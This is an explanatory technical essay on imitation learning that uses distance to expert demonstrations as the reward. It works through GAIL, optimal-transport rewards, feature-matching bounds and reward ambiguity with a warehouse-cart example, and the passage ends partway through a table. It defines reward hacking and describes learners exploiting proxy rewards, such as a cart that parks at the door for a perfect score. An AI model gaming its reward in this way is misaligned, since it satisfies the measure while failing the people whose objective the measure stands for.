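# Learned distance to expert demonstrations as a reward: what it misses and how optimisation exploits it

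## How expert demonstrations are turned into a reward

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recordings of experts doing it. Engineers use it where good behaviour is easier to show than to write down as a formula, as in driving, handling objects with a robot hand, or answering questions in prose. In one family of methods, researchers fit a measure of how far the system's behaviour is from the experts' and train the system to minimise that distance. The system's reward is its closeness to the recordings. This training serves the experts only to the extent that the measured closeness corresponds to what they care about.

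A *demonstration* is a recording of an expert doing the task, either as a sequence of situations and actions or as a written response. The *learner* is the AI system in training, and its *policy* is the function that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in the current situation. A *reward* is a number attached to a situation, or to a situation and an action together. Reinforcement learning trains the learner by trial and error to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Mu and Su (2023), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations*, describe the usual formal framework, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations (called states), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.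 In imitation learning, the reward function is missing. The *expert objective* is what the experts care about, whether or not it shows in the recordings, and the learner never observes it.

Suppose a delivery cart is in a warehouse corridor of five squares, with the door at square 1 and a shelf at square 5. At each step the cart can move forward, wait, or turn off into a side bay. The expert drives it forward four times, from the door to the shelf. The demonstration is four situation-action pairs: forward from square 1, forward from square 2, and so on up to square 4. A half-trained learner waits twice at the door and then moves forward twice.

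The *occupancy measure* of a policy is how often it visits each pair of situation and action. Over the four steps, the expert's occupancy measure puts a quarter of its weight on each forward move. The learner's puts half on waiting at square 1, a quarter on moving forward from square 1 and a quarter on moving forward from square 2. For tasks with no fixed end, researchers use a discounted version, which *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) normalises so that the shares add up to one:

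$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a \mid \pi)$$

A policy's average reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward times its share of the policy's visits. Within one environment, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds its method on this known result. A learner that reproduced the expert's visits exactly would therefore collect the expert's reward, whatever that reward is. A learner that matches them only approximately may collect less, and the performance guarantees for imitation bound the shortfall.

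### Copying actions, and why researchers looked further

The simplest way to use demonstrations, *behavioural cloning*, involves no reward. It trains the learner to predict the expert's next action from a fixed set of recordings, much as a classifier is trained to label photographs. It needs no practice in the environment, but the recordings cover only the situations the expert got into. If the cart turns into a side bay by mistake, no recording shows the way out, so its next action is close to a guess, and a bad guess can take it further off course.

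Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. Suppose the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the expert's own situations, and each step costs at most 1. Its total cost over $T$ steps can then exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$, and on some tasks the excess does grow with the square of $T$. With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, a cart whose errors were independent would make one per run on average, while a cart that never recovers from its first error makes about 37. The paper's remedy, DAgger, is to run the learner, ask the expert what they would have done in the situations it reached, add the answers to the data and train again. It works well where errors are recoverable, but it needs an expert to be available throughout training.

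Later theory has weakened this argument somewhat. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) at first seemed to strengthen it by proving that in the worst case no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth, even one that can query the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, then showed that the growth depends heavily on the setup. They trained clones with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability, and assumed that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's. If one set of parameters governs every step and the total reward of a run has a fixed range, the number of demonstrations the clone needs does not grow with the length of the run. If every step carries its own reward, the number grows linearly for a deterministic expert. For experts who act partly at random, the quadratic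 growth can return. In their experiments on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with longer runs.

Compounding error is real under some conditions, but it is a weaker general reason to abandon cloning than it seemed in 2010. Scarce data has held up better as a reason. Ho and Ermon compared cloning with their own closeness-based method on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies trained on the true objective. On the hardest task, a running humanoid, cloning never got above 60 per cent of expert performance, while their method matched the expert at every dataset size they tried. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed less data than their method. Such comparisons are also designed in ways that disadvantage cloning. In *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020) kept only one in twenty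 recorded steps on most of their tasks, which they said was to create a low-data regime in which cloned policies drift.

The alternative to cloning is to let the learner practise and score what it does. A cart in a side bay then gets a low score, and by trial and error it can find the moves that bring the score back up. Such a score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that the learner maximises in place of the expert objective, which nobody has written down. If the score is the negative of a measure fitted to demonstrations, that measure is a *learned distance*.

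### Distance to recorded states

The most direct construction looks up the closest recorded state and charges the learner for the gap. Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, write this nearest-state reward as

$$\hat r(s_t) = -\min_{s^e \in \tau^e} \mathrm{Dist}(s_t, s^e)$$

where $\tau^e$ is the expert's recorded run and $\mathrm{Dist}$ is any distance between two states. In the corridor, with distance counted in squares, the dawdling learner gets a perfect score. It stood on squares 1, 1, 1 and 2 when it chose its four actions, and the expert's run contains both squares.

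*Optimal transport* closes that gap by letting each recorded state count only once. Dadashi and colleagues explain it with piles of dirt and holes. Each of the learner's $T$ steps is a pile of size $1/T$, each of the $D$ recorded steps is a hole of size $1/D$, and someone must move all the dirt into the holes with as little hauling as possible. A transport plan $\theta$ lists how much of pile $i$ goes to hole $j$, and the cheapest plan gives the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of steps:

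$$W_1 = \min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\theta_{ij}\,d(x_i, y_j), \qquad \sum_j \theta_{ij} = \tfrac1T,\quad \sum_i \theta_{ij} = \tfrac1D$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the learner's steps and $y_j$ is a recorded expert step. The expert stood on squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The dawdling learner stood on squares 1, 1, 1 and 2, and each of its steps must be matched to a different expert step. The matched steps are 0, 1, 2 and 2 squares apart, an average of 1.25 per step, whereas the nearest-state rule treated the same run as a perfect match.

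Each step's reward depends on its share of the transport plan's total cost. The optimal plan can only be computed once the run is over, because an expert step may be better matched to a later step of the run than to an earlier one. Dadashi and colleagues therefore use a greedy method that matches each step, as it happens, to the nearest expert steps with unmatched weight. In their three-step illustration, the greedy plan has a total cost of 7, compared with 5 for the optimal plan. The greedy cost can never fall below the true distance, so reducing it pushes the distance down as well. The reward for step $i$ is a decreasing function of its cost $c_i$. In their experiments this is $5\exp(-k c_i)$, where the constant $k$ adjusts for the length of the run and the number of measured quantities. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the greedy method with Sinkhorn imitation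 learning, which computes a slightly smoothed version of the optimal plan and derives the rewards from it.

A transport plan ignores the order in which states are visited. A cart that ran the corridor backwards, from square 4 to square 1, would match the demonstration perfectly if the comparison used squares alone. Dong and colleagues tested how much this matters on 32 benchmarks, comparing nearest-state and transport rules in both order-blind and order-aware versions. When the learner trained on a fixed stock of past runs, the nearest-state rule, which takes less computation, often did as well as transport or better. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot it scored 87, against 66 for transport, 30 for cloning and 95 for a learner given the true reward. When the learner had to explore for itself, order-blind rules produced little or no learning, and the choice between nearest-state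 and transport mattered less. The researchers chose the single demonstration for the fixed-stock tests by its true reward, as the best run in the dataset, so those results concern closeness to a run already known to be good.

### A classifier as the reward

The second family replaces the distance measure with a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell expert behaviour from the learner's. The reward is the classifier's score for how expert the learner's behaviour looks. The idea comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator against a classifier that tried to tell generated pictures from real ones.

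Ho and Ermon reached the same scheme from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from demonstrations a reward that the expert could have been maximising. They proved that training a policy on such a reward amounts to seeking a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, where the restrictions on the inferred reward determine what "close" means. With no restrictions, the match is exact. An exact match is useless with real data, because a finite set of recordings contains no visits to most pairs of situation and action, and the learner would have to avoid all of those pairs. Ho and Ermon therefore found a softer penalty that takes the form of a classification problem.

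Their algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning or GAIL, repeats a short loop:

1. Run the current policy and collect the pairs of situation and action it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates these pairs better from the expert's.
3. Use the discriminator's score as the reward and change the policy slightly in the direction that raises it.

The repeated second step is *refitting*: retraining the discriminator on the learner's latest behaviour. Write $D(s,a)$ for the probability that the discriminator assigns to "expert". (Ho and Ermon use $D$ for the opposite probability, so $D$ and $1-D$ trade places in their formulas.) The discriminator maximises

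$$V(\pi, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

which is the negative of the ordinary classification loss, and the policy minimises it. Only the second term depends on the policy, so minimising $V$ means maximising the reward $-\log(1-D)$.

Goodfellow and colleagues found the best discriminator in two lines. At any one pair, let the expert's density be $a$ and the learner's $b$. The pair contributes $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ to $V$ when the discriminator outputs $y$. Setting the derivative $a/y - b/(1-y)$ to zero gives $y = a/(a+b)$. *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) states the result for imitation:

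$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. For the cart this comes to:

| Situation and action | Expert's share | Learner's share | Best $D$ | Reward $-\ln(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1, wait | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Square 1, forward | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Square 2, forward | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Square 3, forward | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | no upper limit |
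| Square 4, forward | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | no upper limit |

Waiting earns nothing, and the moves the learner has yet to make earn most. (A real network never outputs exactly 1, so its rewards stay finite.)

Putting $D^*$ back into $V$ shows what the contest minimises:

$$V(\pi, D^*) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(\rho_E, \rho_\pi)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far each of the two distributions lies from their even mixture. It is zero only when they are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$ when they do not overlap. In the table it is exactly half the maximum. Each policy step raises the score given by a frozen discriminator, which lowers $V$. This also lowers the divergence, provided that the step is small and the discriminator was close to its best. The best discriminator, $D^*$, maximises $V$, so although a small change in the policy shifts $D^*$ slightly, that shift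 has no first-order effect on $V$. Goodfellow and colleagues prove convergence under these conditions for a generator of unlimited capacity, but acknowledge that networks of realistic size have no such guarantee. They also warn against training the generator for long without updating the discriminator, because the generator then collapses onto a few outputs.

At the end of successful training, $D$ is one half everywhere and the reward is constant. The score compares how often experts make a move with how often the current learner makes it. A move that wrecks the cargo and one that only looks clumsy get the same score if experts make the two moves equally often and so does the learner.

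The formula that converts $D$ into a reward also matters more than the theory suggests. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained over 500,000 learners to compare such choices. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so longer runs earn more regardless of what happens in them, while $\log D$ is always negative and favours runs that stop early. The positive reward did much better on tasks where a run ends when the simulated robot falls over. Its advantage disappeared once the researchers removed the incentive to prolong or shorten runs, so they concluded that much of the apparent imitation had come from the sign of the reward.

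### The choice of metric

Optimal transport computes a distance between runs from a distance between single steps, which someone has to supply. The result is a graded signal. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (2023) points out that the Wasserstein distance is still meaningful when the learner and the expert have no states in common. In that case the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, whether the cart is one square from the expert's path or forty.

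Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, show that the choice of distance metric can determine whether a learner reaches the goal. They built a small grid world with impassable barriers between some cells, recorded one expert run to a goal, and trained learners on different rewards. Under a reward based on straight-line distance, the learner moved to the cells just above the goal and stayed there. Those cells are next to the expert's path on the map, but a barrier separates them from it and the way round is long. Their own reward instead uses distance under the world's dynamics. They trained a second classifier to judge whether one state can lead to another in a single step, and rewarded the learner for reaching cells from which one move leads onto the expert's path. That learner reached the goal, as did one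 with a GAIL-style reward, which rewards only the expert's own moves, though the GAIL-style learner took longer to train.

Both distances are geometrically correct, but they differ on whether a cell behind a wall counts as near the goal, and only someone who knows the task's purpose can decide which is right. Better measurements of the state do not always help, because a straight-line distance is the same in both directions. Chiang and colleagues give the example of a motorway, where moving forward at speed is normal and moving backward is dangerous or impossible. Their own metric also relies on an assumption, that a lost learner should return to the expert's path before anything else, even where a shorter way to the goal exists. They consider this the most conservative choice when the true reward is unknown. This is a reasonable guess about what experts would want.

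Less visible choices also shape the reward. Dadashi and colleagues divide each measured quantity by its spread in the demonstrations, so the reward is most sensitive to deviations in quantities the experts kept nearly constant. This is probably sensible for the posture of a running robot, but it goes wrong where the experts kept something constant by accident. With a discriminator, designers don't have to specify a metric, but they still choose the network's inputs and their scale. Orsini and colleagues found that rescaling the inputs often changed performance far more than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm did, improving it on some tasks and worsening it on others.

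### From closeness to preference

All these rewards rest on the assumption that experts would prefer whichever behaviour is closer to their own. This is safe when the distance is zero, at least if the comparison covers everything that matters to the experts. But training happens at distances above zero, where the measure has to rank imperfect behaviours against each other, and the demonstrations don't show which failures the experts would mind least.

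Two more carts illustrate the difficulty. The expert's run covers five squares, including the shelf. The first cart follows the expert's path but stops for good at square 4, one square short of the shelf, and delivers nothing. Its transport distance is 0.2 squares per step. The second cart moves one square to the side for the middle three squares, perhaps to avoid a spill, and reaches the shelf on time. Its distance is 0.6, three times that of the cart that failed to deliver.

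A ranking error of this kind does harm mainly when the learner finds the behaviour that the measure overrates. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, and a long search tends to find such errors. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the learner raises its proxy reward in ways that do not advance the expert objective or that set it back. Under the nearest-state reward, a cart that parks permanently at the door gets a perfect score at every step, so moving cannot increase its reward.

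## When a small distance to the expert guarantees good behaviour

A small enough distance to the expert can rule out a large loss, even if the distance ranks two failures in the wrong order. The standard result of this kind is in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their motivating example is motorway driving. A driver can list what matters (following distance, speed, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians) without being able to say how to weigh these things against each other. Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive but could not confidently write down this trade-off themselves.

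### The bound for known features

A *feature map* $\phi$ is the list of measured properties through which a method compares behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's gives each situation $k$ numbers between 0 and 1. They assume that the expert objective is a weighted sum of these numbers, $w\cdot\phi(s)$, where the learner knows the features but not the weights $w$. Write $\bar\phi(\pi)$ for the features averaged over everything a policy visits. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the policy's average reward per step is $w\cdot\bar\phi(\pi)$. The gap between expert and learner is then

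$$|w\cdot\bar\phi(\pi_E) - w\cdot\bar\phi(\pi)| = |w\cdot(\bar\phi(\pi_E)-\bar\phi(\pi))|$$

$$\le \|w\|_2\,\|\bar\phi(\pi_E)-\bar\phi(\pi)\|_2 \le e$$

if the weights have length at most 1 and the average features lie at most $e$ apart. The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. (Abbeel and Ng work with discounted sums over a whole run, which multiplies both sides by $1/(1-\gamma)$. They also require the absolute weights to sum to at most 1, but the proof needs only their Euclidean length.)

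Suppose the warehouse managers give weight 0.6 to the delivery cart's punctuality and 0.8 to its keeping clear of people. The expert averages 0.95 and 0.90 on these, and the learner 0.92 and 0.86. The gaps are 0.03 and 0.04, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$. The loss is $0.6\times0.03+0.8\times0.04=0.05$, which equals the bound because the weights are in the same proportion as the gaps, the worst case. If the managers cared only about punctuality, with weight 1, the loss would be 0.03.

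The learner doesn't need to find the true weights, though Abbeel and Ng's algorithm guesses at them along the way. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy to do as well as possible under those weights. It stops when the margin falls to $e$. The guarantee depends only on the match in average features, so it holds even if the last weights poorly describe what the expert values. The final policy can be a mixture that picks one of the trained policies at random at the start of each run. Such a mixture may match the expert's averages even though no single run resembles the expert's, which is harmless only if the objective is a sum over steps.

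The guarantee is also relative to the demonstrator. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The learner reproduced that style, averaging 0.133 on the collision feature compared with the demonstrator's 0.117. For the careful style, the learner averaged 0.0001 and the demonstrator 0.

Since the bound works in both directions, a learner that matches the expert closely cannot do much better than the expert either. Ho and Ermon describe a one-sided variant for designers who know that every feature is a cost, meaning that less of it is always better. The distance is then the largest amount by which the learner exceeds the expert on any single cost, so a learner can beat the expert on all of them without penalty.

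### From features to discriminators

A weighted sum of hand-picked features is a narrow description of what people care about. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, extend the argument to any class $\mathcal{F}$ of scoring functions. The distance is the largest gap in average score that any function in the class can produce between learner and expert:

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(\pi,\pi_E)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[f(s,a)]\big)$$

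Training a discriminator amounts to searching a class of functions for the one whose average under the learner most exceeds its average under the expert. The distance is that largest gap. If the class contains the expert's objective with its sign flipped, the learner's loss is one of the gaps, so it cannot exceed the distance. The same bound holds for every other objective whose negative is in the class. Abbeel and Ng's result is the special case in which the class consists of weighted sums of features, with weight vectors of length at most 1. Ho and Ermon show that this class gives exactly the Euclidean distance between average features.

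The Wasserstein distance fits the same pattern. Xu, Li and Yu (2020) note in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* that its class consists of all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. This accounts for the two carts that the transport distance ranked wrongly. If each step at the shelf is worth $v$ and every other step is worth nothing, the objective changes by up to $v$ per square, so the loss per step can be at most $v$ times the distance. The cart that stopped one square short had a distance of 0.2 and lost $0.2v$. The cart that went round a spill had a distance of 0.6 and could have lost up to $0.6v$, but it lost nothing. Both results are within the bound. A smaller distance lowers the maximum possible loss, but the actual loss can be well below that maximum, so the cart with the smaller distance can still lose more.

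Matching the expert's visits as well as its actions also keeps the bound on the loss from growing with the square of the run's length. Swamy and colleagues show that if the per-step distance is $\epsilon$, with the scoring functions scaled down by half, the total loss over $T$ steps is at most $2T\epsilon$. Suppose a cart makes runs of 100 steps, and in 1 run out of 100 its first step takes it into a bay with no exit, where each step adds a loss of 1. Its average loss is about 1 per run. Behavioural cloning checks the cart's actions only in the expert's situations, where it errs 1 per cent of the time at one step out of 100. This gives an average error of 0.0001, which has to be multiplied by $T^2$ to reach the true loss. A comparison of visits includes all the time spent in the bay, about 1 per cent of the total, so multiplying by $T$ is enough.

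Getting the tighter bound requires a harder search. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a task shaped like a tree, in which every action leads to a new branch. With two actions and 20 steps, the learner has over a million possible runs to search through for one that matches the expert's visits. A method that only compares actions in recorded situations has 40 options to consider, two at each step. The theorem applies once the learner has found a close match, which may be the difficult part.

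### A distance that covers every objective

The strongest version of the guarantee uses the class of all functions with values between 0 and 1. The distance is then the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. Let $d$ be this distance between the expert's occupancy measure and the learner's, and let $r$ be any objective that scores each recorded pair of situation and action between 0 and 1. The learner's loss per step is

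$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)\le d$$

Only the pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner can add to the loss. Their excess shares sum to $d$, and each is multiplied by a reward of at most 1, so the loss is at most $d$. Xu and colleagues prove the equivalent result for rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, where the loss over a discounted run is at most $2R_{\max}d/(1-\gamma)$.

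The cart that waited twice at the door is at distance 0.5 from the expert, because half of its visits would have to move elsewhere to match the expert's. If the objective rewards only moves from squares 3 and 4, the expert averages 0.5 per step and the learner 0, which is the largest gap the bound allows. Over 100 steps, a learner with $d=0.02$ can fall at most 2 points short of the expert under any objective of this kind. Demonstrations usually fit many different rewards, but that doesn't matter here, because the learner does well enough under all of them. At $d=0$, the learner loses nothing under any reward, which is the exact-match result.

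This guarantee answers the worry that a learner might imitate well and still fail at the task, but it requires a very close match. GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and Xu and colleagues show that total variation can be as large as the square root of twice that divergence. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.02 per step this way requires a divergence of no more than 0.0002. Reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 tightens the guarantee only by a factor of 10.

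### What the guarantee assumes

The argument from closeness to good performance has four premises:

1. The expert objective depends only on what the demonstrations record.
2. The class of functions behind the distance can express that objective.
3. The learner's true behaviour, and not only a sample of it, is close to the experts' under that distance.
4. The learner will work in conditions like those in which it trained.

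If all four hold, the learner performs nearly as well as the experts. Each can fail separately, with a different result.

#### Something that matters is missing from the recordings

Suppose the managers also give weight 0.5 to whether the cargo arrives intact, and the recordings contain nothing about the cargo. The expert averages 0.9 on this property, while the learner corners hard and averages 0.1.

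| Property | Weight | Expert | Learner | Loss | In the distance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.018 | yes |
| Clear of people | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.032 | yes |
| Cargo intact | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.400 | no |

The loss is now 0.45, nine times the distance of 0.05. The distance would still be 0.05 if every load arrived in pieces, and it would have been about 0.80 if the feature map had included the cargo. Total variation does not help, because it also compares only recorded situations and actions.

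Recordings can also leave out what the experts were responding to. For example, an expert driver may slow down on hearing a forklift, but the recording has no sound. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) studies this case. The scoring functions depend on the hidden context, so the learner cannot compute the scores from the recordings and therefore cannot play the matching game in its ordinary form.

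#### The distance is insensitive to something the recordings contain

If the recordings include pictures of the cargo but the feature map leaves them out, the same information is lost, but it is easier to restore. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) measures how much damage such an omission can do. Its example is a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and runs start in each cell equally often. The learner's only feature is whether it is in the middle cell. The expert goes right and then moves back and forth between the two best cells. A learner that goes left and moves back and forth between the two worst cells has exactly the same average feature value, but its true return is the negative of the expert's.

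Haug and colleagues measure the size of the problem by the *teaching risk*, which is the length of the part of the weight vector that the learner's features cannot express. For the cart, it is the 0.5 weight on the cargo, before the weights are rescaled to length 1. Their bound on the loss has two terms. The first shrinks as the measured match improves. The second is the teaching risk times the largest possible difference between two policies' true features, and better imitation does not change it. It shrinks only if someone adds the missing features, and choosing them requires a teacher who knows what the objective depends on.

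Discriminators have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. Xu and colleagues give the extreme case of a discriminator that can output only constants, which puts every learner at distance zero. A more practical case is a distance that compares only states. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, construct a game with three states and two cooperating players in which the experts and the learners each spend a third of their time in every state. The experts move between states by high-reward transitions and the learners by low-reward ones, so each expert receives an average reward of 2/3 per step while each learner receives −1.

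This premise has reasonable defences. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022) argues that the true cost usually depends on a few key properties, that only their weights are unknown, and that the features can themselves be complicated functions learned from raw observations. Abbeel and Ng point out that if the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of features by at most $\eta$ in any situation, the extra loss per step is at most $2\eta$. They add that with a separate feature for every pair of situation and action, a weighted sum can express any reward. However, using that many features greatly increases the number of demonstrations needed.

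#### The match is not as close as it looks

A learner may be unable to match the expert. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's AI control blog hosted on Arbital, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. The classifier learns to recognise the human by the star. The learner then spends its time trying for stars and scores very few points, although it could have matched the human's score by other means. The bound still holds, but it rules out very little because the distance never becomes small. Christiano suggests that the human stop collecting stars and demonstrate a way of playing that the learner can copy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) develops theory for learners that cannot represent the expert's policy, though it still assumes that the true reward belongs to the chosen reward class.

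The distance may also be small by chance. Suppose the experts stop to check a fire door on a fifth of their runs, and the learner never does. With five demonstrations, there is a 33 per cent chance ($0.8^5$) that none of them includes the check. The measured gap in how often they check is then zero, although the true gap is 0.2. With 20 demonstrations, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

Abbeel and Ng calculate how many demonstrations are enough to exclude such accidents for all $k$ features at once. For a loss of at most $e$ per step with probability $1-\delta$, it suffices to have

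$$m\ge\frac{2k}{e^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

With two features, a permitted loss of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 7,000 runs, rising to about 3.1 million with one feature for each of 400 pairs of situation and action. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer runs can be enough in practice. On a simulated grid with 64 features, Abbeel and Ng's learner came close to the expert after only a few demonstrations. But the theorem gives no guarantee for a system trained on a few recordings with a rich feature map.

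A designer using a discriminator needs the distance computed from samples to be close to the distance between the policies themselves, a property defined in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020). The most demanding distances lack this property. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) gives the example of a sample from a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. Unless the sample is astronomically large, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between it and the distribution that produced it is at the maximum. Such a distance can therefore place a perfect imitator far from the expert while giving a perfect score to a learner that only replays the recorded points.

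A discriminator of limited size avoids this problem but misses real differences. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) reports that a network with $p$ parameters cannot reliably distinguish a varied distribution from one containing only a limited number of examples, where that number is roughly proportional to $p$. Xu and colleagues put both effects into one bound for GAIL. A richer class of discriminators can express the true reward with less scaling, which reduces the loss, but estimating the distance then takes more data. The right discriminator therefore depends on how many objectives the distance must cover and how many demonstrations are available. In their experiments on simulated robots, a moderate penalty on how sharply the discriminator's output could change worked better than a heavy penalty or none.

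#### The conditions change after training

All of these bounds compare occupancy measures in one environment. If someone leaves a pallet in the warehouse corridor, both the expert and the learner will face new situations, and their earlier behaviour is weak evidence of what either will do there. Bergerault and colleagues prove that two policies with exactly the same occupancy measure choose the same actions in every situation they visit, but the policies can still differ in any way elsewhere.

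Other agents can create such situations on purpose. Suppose two carts meet at a crossing. Expert drivers never cut in, because they know the other driver would refuse to give way, so the recordings never show that refusal. A learner can match these recordings perfectly and still give way every time someone cuts in, which other drivers will soon exploit. Bergerault and colleagues show that even after an exact match, another player's gain from deviating can still grow in proportion to the effective length of the run, the fastest rate possible. The gain disappears if the experts visit every situation at least occasionally, since an exact match then fixes the learner's actions everywhere. In large environments, a finite set of recordings covers far too few situations to meet this condition.

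## What demonstrations leave open about the expert's preferences

When a pallet blocks the corridor, the experts know what they want and can choose accordingly. A learner could do the same if it could infer their objective from the demonstrations, but often it can't, because many objectives lead to the same recorded behaviour and differ only in situations that nobody recorded.

### The road and the grass

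Suppose an expert drives a cart between two buildings. The road between them takes 4 steps, and a path over the grass beside it takes 6. The expert takes the road every time. One objective gives a penalty of 1 per step and nothing else. Another adds a penalty of 100 for crossing the grass.

| Route | Steps | Cost if only steps count | Cost if grass adds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 4 | 4 | 4 |
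| Grass | 6 | 6 | 106 |
| Paved detour | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The road is the best route under both objectives, so even a thousand more recordings of the same trip would not show which one the expert has. The recordings are also consistent with any penalty for driving on the grass, and with any bonus of less than 2. If someone digs up the road, leaving only the grass and a paved detour of 12 steps, an expert who only counts steps will cross the grass, while one who also minds driving on it will take the detour. The choice changes at a grass penalty of 6, and we can't tell from the recordings whether the true penalty is above or below that.

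A learner that minimises its distance to the recorded states can choose a route without knowing the objective, but its choice depends on the metric. Suppose the grass path runs one square to the side of the road, while the detour goes four squares out on the other side, along, and back. The distances from each square on a route to the nearest recorded square add up to 5 for the grass and 32 for the detour, so the learner drives over the grass. If the metric also adds a penalty $k$ for every square with a different surface from the road, the grass path's total becomes $5+5k$ because it has five such squares, and the learner takes the detour once $k$ is above 5.4.

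Whoever sets $k$ is in effect deciding how heavily the reward penalises grass. Dadashi and colleagues' rule of dividing each quantity by its spread in the demonstrations doesn't help here, because the expert never varied the surface or the sideways position, so both spreads are zero. An ideal discriminator doesn't help either, because it gives both routes a score of zero, as the expert made none of the moves on either.

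### Which objectives fit the same recordings

Inverse reinforcement learning has had this problem from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) derived the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and they called degeneracy, the existence of many such rewards, a key issue. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstrations because every policy is optimal under it (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*).

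Ng and Russell responded by preferring the reward under which the expert beats other policies by the widest margin. In the example, the road beats the grass by 2 if the only penalty is 1 per step, and by 102 if crossing the grass adds a penalty of 100, so this rule would select the reward with the grass penalty. But raising the step penalty to 100 in the first reward would increase its margin to 200 without changing any decisions, and the rule would then select that reward instead. The rule therefore needs a convention for the scale of rewards, and that convention can determine which reward it selects.

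Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify the changes to a reward that leave the observable behaviour the same. The best known is *potential shaping*, which gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

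A run gains a state's number, $\Phi$, when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes the two amounts cancel exactly. If $\Phi$ is zero where the task ends, only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy. For example, without discounting, a bonus of 1 for each step towards the destination and a penalty of 1 for each step away would add 4 to every route's total. The road would still beat the grass by 2, so this ambiguity is harmless.

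A second change, which Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the average fixed. Suppose a move lands the cart on a dry tile or a wet one with equal probability. A reward of 1 on both tiles has the same average as 2 on the dry tile and 0 on the wet one, so an expert who maximises average reward behaves identically under both. The broadest change they consider, an *optimality-preserving transformation*, can alter the reward in any way that keeps the same actions best.

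How much stays open depends on what researchers observe and what they assume about the expert. Skalse and colleagues' results, which assume unlimited data, include these:

| What researchers observe | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| How often a noisy expert takes each action, in every state | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
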